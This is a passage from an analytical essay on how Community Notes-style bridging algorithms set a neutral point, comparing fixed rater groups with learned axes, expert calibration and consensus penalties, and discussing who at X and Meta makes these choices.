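A platform could combine the two methods by using fixed groups to decide what passes and fitting a learned axis to the same ratings only as a monitor. If the learned axis stopped matching any of the named groups, the organiser would know to look for a new divide. A change in the rater pool could still rotate the learned axis, but that rotation would no longer change which items pass.

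Using fixed groups requires personal information that a platform may not have. Fixed groups are also easy to exploit if people can state their own group, because a campaigner could claim to belong to the other party and supply the missing approval. With a learned axis, the campaigner would have to build a rating history that places the account on the other side. That takes more work, though Selvam and colleagues show that it is possible.

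### Outside reference points for neutral

Adding raters and axes still leaves the neutral point undetermined. Gamba and colleagues suggest using expert-labelled notes to set it. Dividing the gap between a note's fitted score and the experts' score by the note's position gives the neutral point.

In the earlier table, notes A and B had fitted scores of 0.55 and 0.85 when the pool mean was 0.5. If experts rate them at their true qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the fitted scores are off by −0.25 and +0.25. The notes' positions are −1 and +1, so the neutral point is at 0.25. The operator can then correct every note in the table by subtracting 0.25 times its position from its score.

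Few labels are needed. If experts' scores have a typical error of 0.1 and the labelled notes are split evenly between 0.4 and −0.4, 25 notes would locate the neutral point to within about 0.05. Reusing the same notes each year would keep the neutral point in place as the pool changed, but it would not stop the axis from turning towards a different disagreement.

Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that this sets the neutral point at the experts' perspective. People who distrust professional fact-checkers would have no reason to accept that neutral point, and Community Notes attracted support partly because it didn't rely on such fact-checkers. An operator could publish the labelled notes so critics could dispute particular judgements. It could also replace the experts with a random sample of the public, which would make the neutral point follow the average member of the public instead of the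 average volunteer.

Gamba and colleagues also suggest using features of a note that indicate quality, such as whether it cites sources. A shift in the neutral point can't change whether a note has a link. But writers can easily add links to poor notes, so links would stop indicating quality if the algorithm gave them much weight.

The operator can also reduce the pull of the pool mean by raising the penalty on consensus scores. The table below shows the effect this would have on a pool with a mean of 0.2, under the simplifying conditions used earlier and with position typically moving a rating by 0.2. The last column is for a note that has ten ratings from a balanced set of people and would score 0.42 without penalties.

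| Penalty on consensus scores relative to positions | Neutral point | Score of the note |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (X's choice) | 0.10 | 0.414 |
| 10 times | 0.07 | 0.408 |
| 20 times | 0.04 | 0.396 |
| 40 times | 0.02 | 0.375 |

At 20 times, the note would drop below X's threshold of 0.40 unless X lowered it. With 100 ratings, the note would still pass, so a heavier penalty mainly holds back notes that few people have rated.

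A very heavy penalty would also hide any real difference in quality between the two sides' notes. If A and B were the only notes, both would score 0.70 regardless of who had rated them.

### Who makes the choices

X's engineers choose the seed terms, the penalties, the number of axes and the people to sample. Contributors affect the outcome by rating but don't vote on the rules. The code is public, so outsiders can see and criticise many of these choices. Gamba and colleagues argue that the penalties look like routine technical settings but are decisions about whose preferences define quality.

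The choices also depend on what the builders had in mind at the time. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman recalls that COVID was an early test of whether people who normally disagree could find the same note helpful. COVID later turned out to divide raters on the second axis, which X's model leaves out.

Operators can change a rule after adopting it. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to its Oversight Board, explains that the company began with X's open-source algorithm but now measures "helpfulness" and "consensus" separately and combines them into a "Helpful Consensus" score. Because helpfulness is based on the number of "helpful" ratings, the size of the rater pool can matter in a way it doesn't in X's formula.

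For public input on AI, the developer or the organisation running the exercise would make the same decisions. Gamba and colleagues propose that a platform treat each perspective as a possible standard of quality and choose among them by an explicit criterion, such as the welfare of a defined public. A developer that did this would have to specify the public before collecting any ratings.
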